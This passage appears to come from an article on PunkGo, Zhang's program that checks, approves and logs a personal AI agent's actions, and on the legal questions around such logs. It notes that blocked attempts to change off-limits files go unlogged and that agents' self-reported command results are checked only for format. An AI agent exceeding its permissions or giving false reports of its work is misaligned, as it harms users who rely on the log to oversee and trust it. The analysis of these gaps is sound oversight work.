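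Zhang built a program called PunkGo to show how this could work. Agents submit their actions to it, and it checks whether each one is allowed, asks the user to approve certain actions, and adds the result to a log the user can verify. It handled about 400 actions a second in tests, far more than a personal agent is likely to need.

PunkGo's log leaves out some of what agents try to do. In one test, Zhang submitted 20 actions, five of which tried to change files that were off limits. By design, PunkGo blocked those five and left them out of the log, but a user would surely want to know that her agent had tried to change system files. PunkGo also lets agents run commands themselves and report the results. It checks the format of these reports but not whether they are true.

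A user who controls the computer that stores her agent's log could rewrite the log. If she and a hotel disagree about what the agent booked, the hotel has little reason to trust it unless she sent anchors to someone else before the dispute.

Her history also contains other people's information, because an agent that answers her email will record what her friends and colleagues wrote. Zhang argues that data protection law generally doesn't apply when people process their own data at home. But the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this household exemption narrowly in 2014, ruling that it didn't cover a home security camera that filmed a public street. An employer or an abusive partner could also pressure her to hand over the history, so she needs to be able to delete it as well as read it.

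When the assistant runs on a company's servers, a user in the EU already has a right to a copy of her personal data. This probably includes predictions about her, such as the assistant's estimate that a hotel stay was worth $420 to her. But the right of access doesn't require the company to create an estimate that the assistant never saved. A right to the assistant's history would let her see what it predicted only if the assistant also had to record its predictions.
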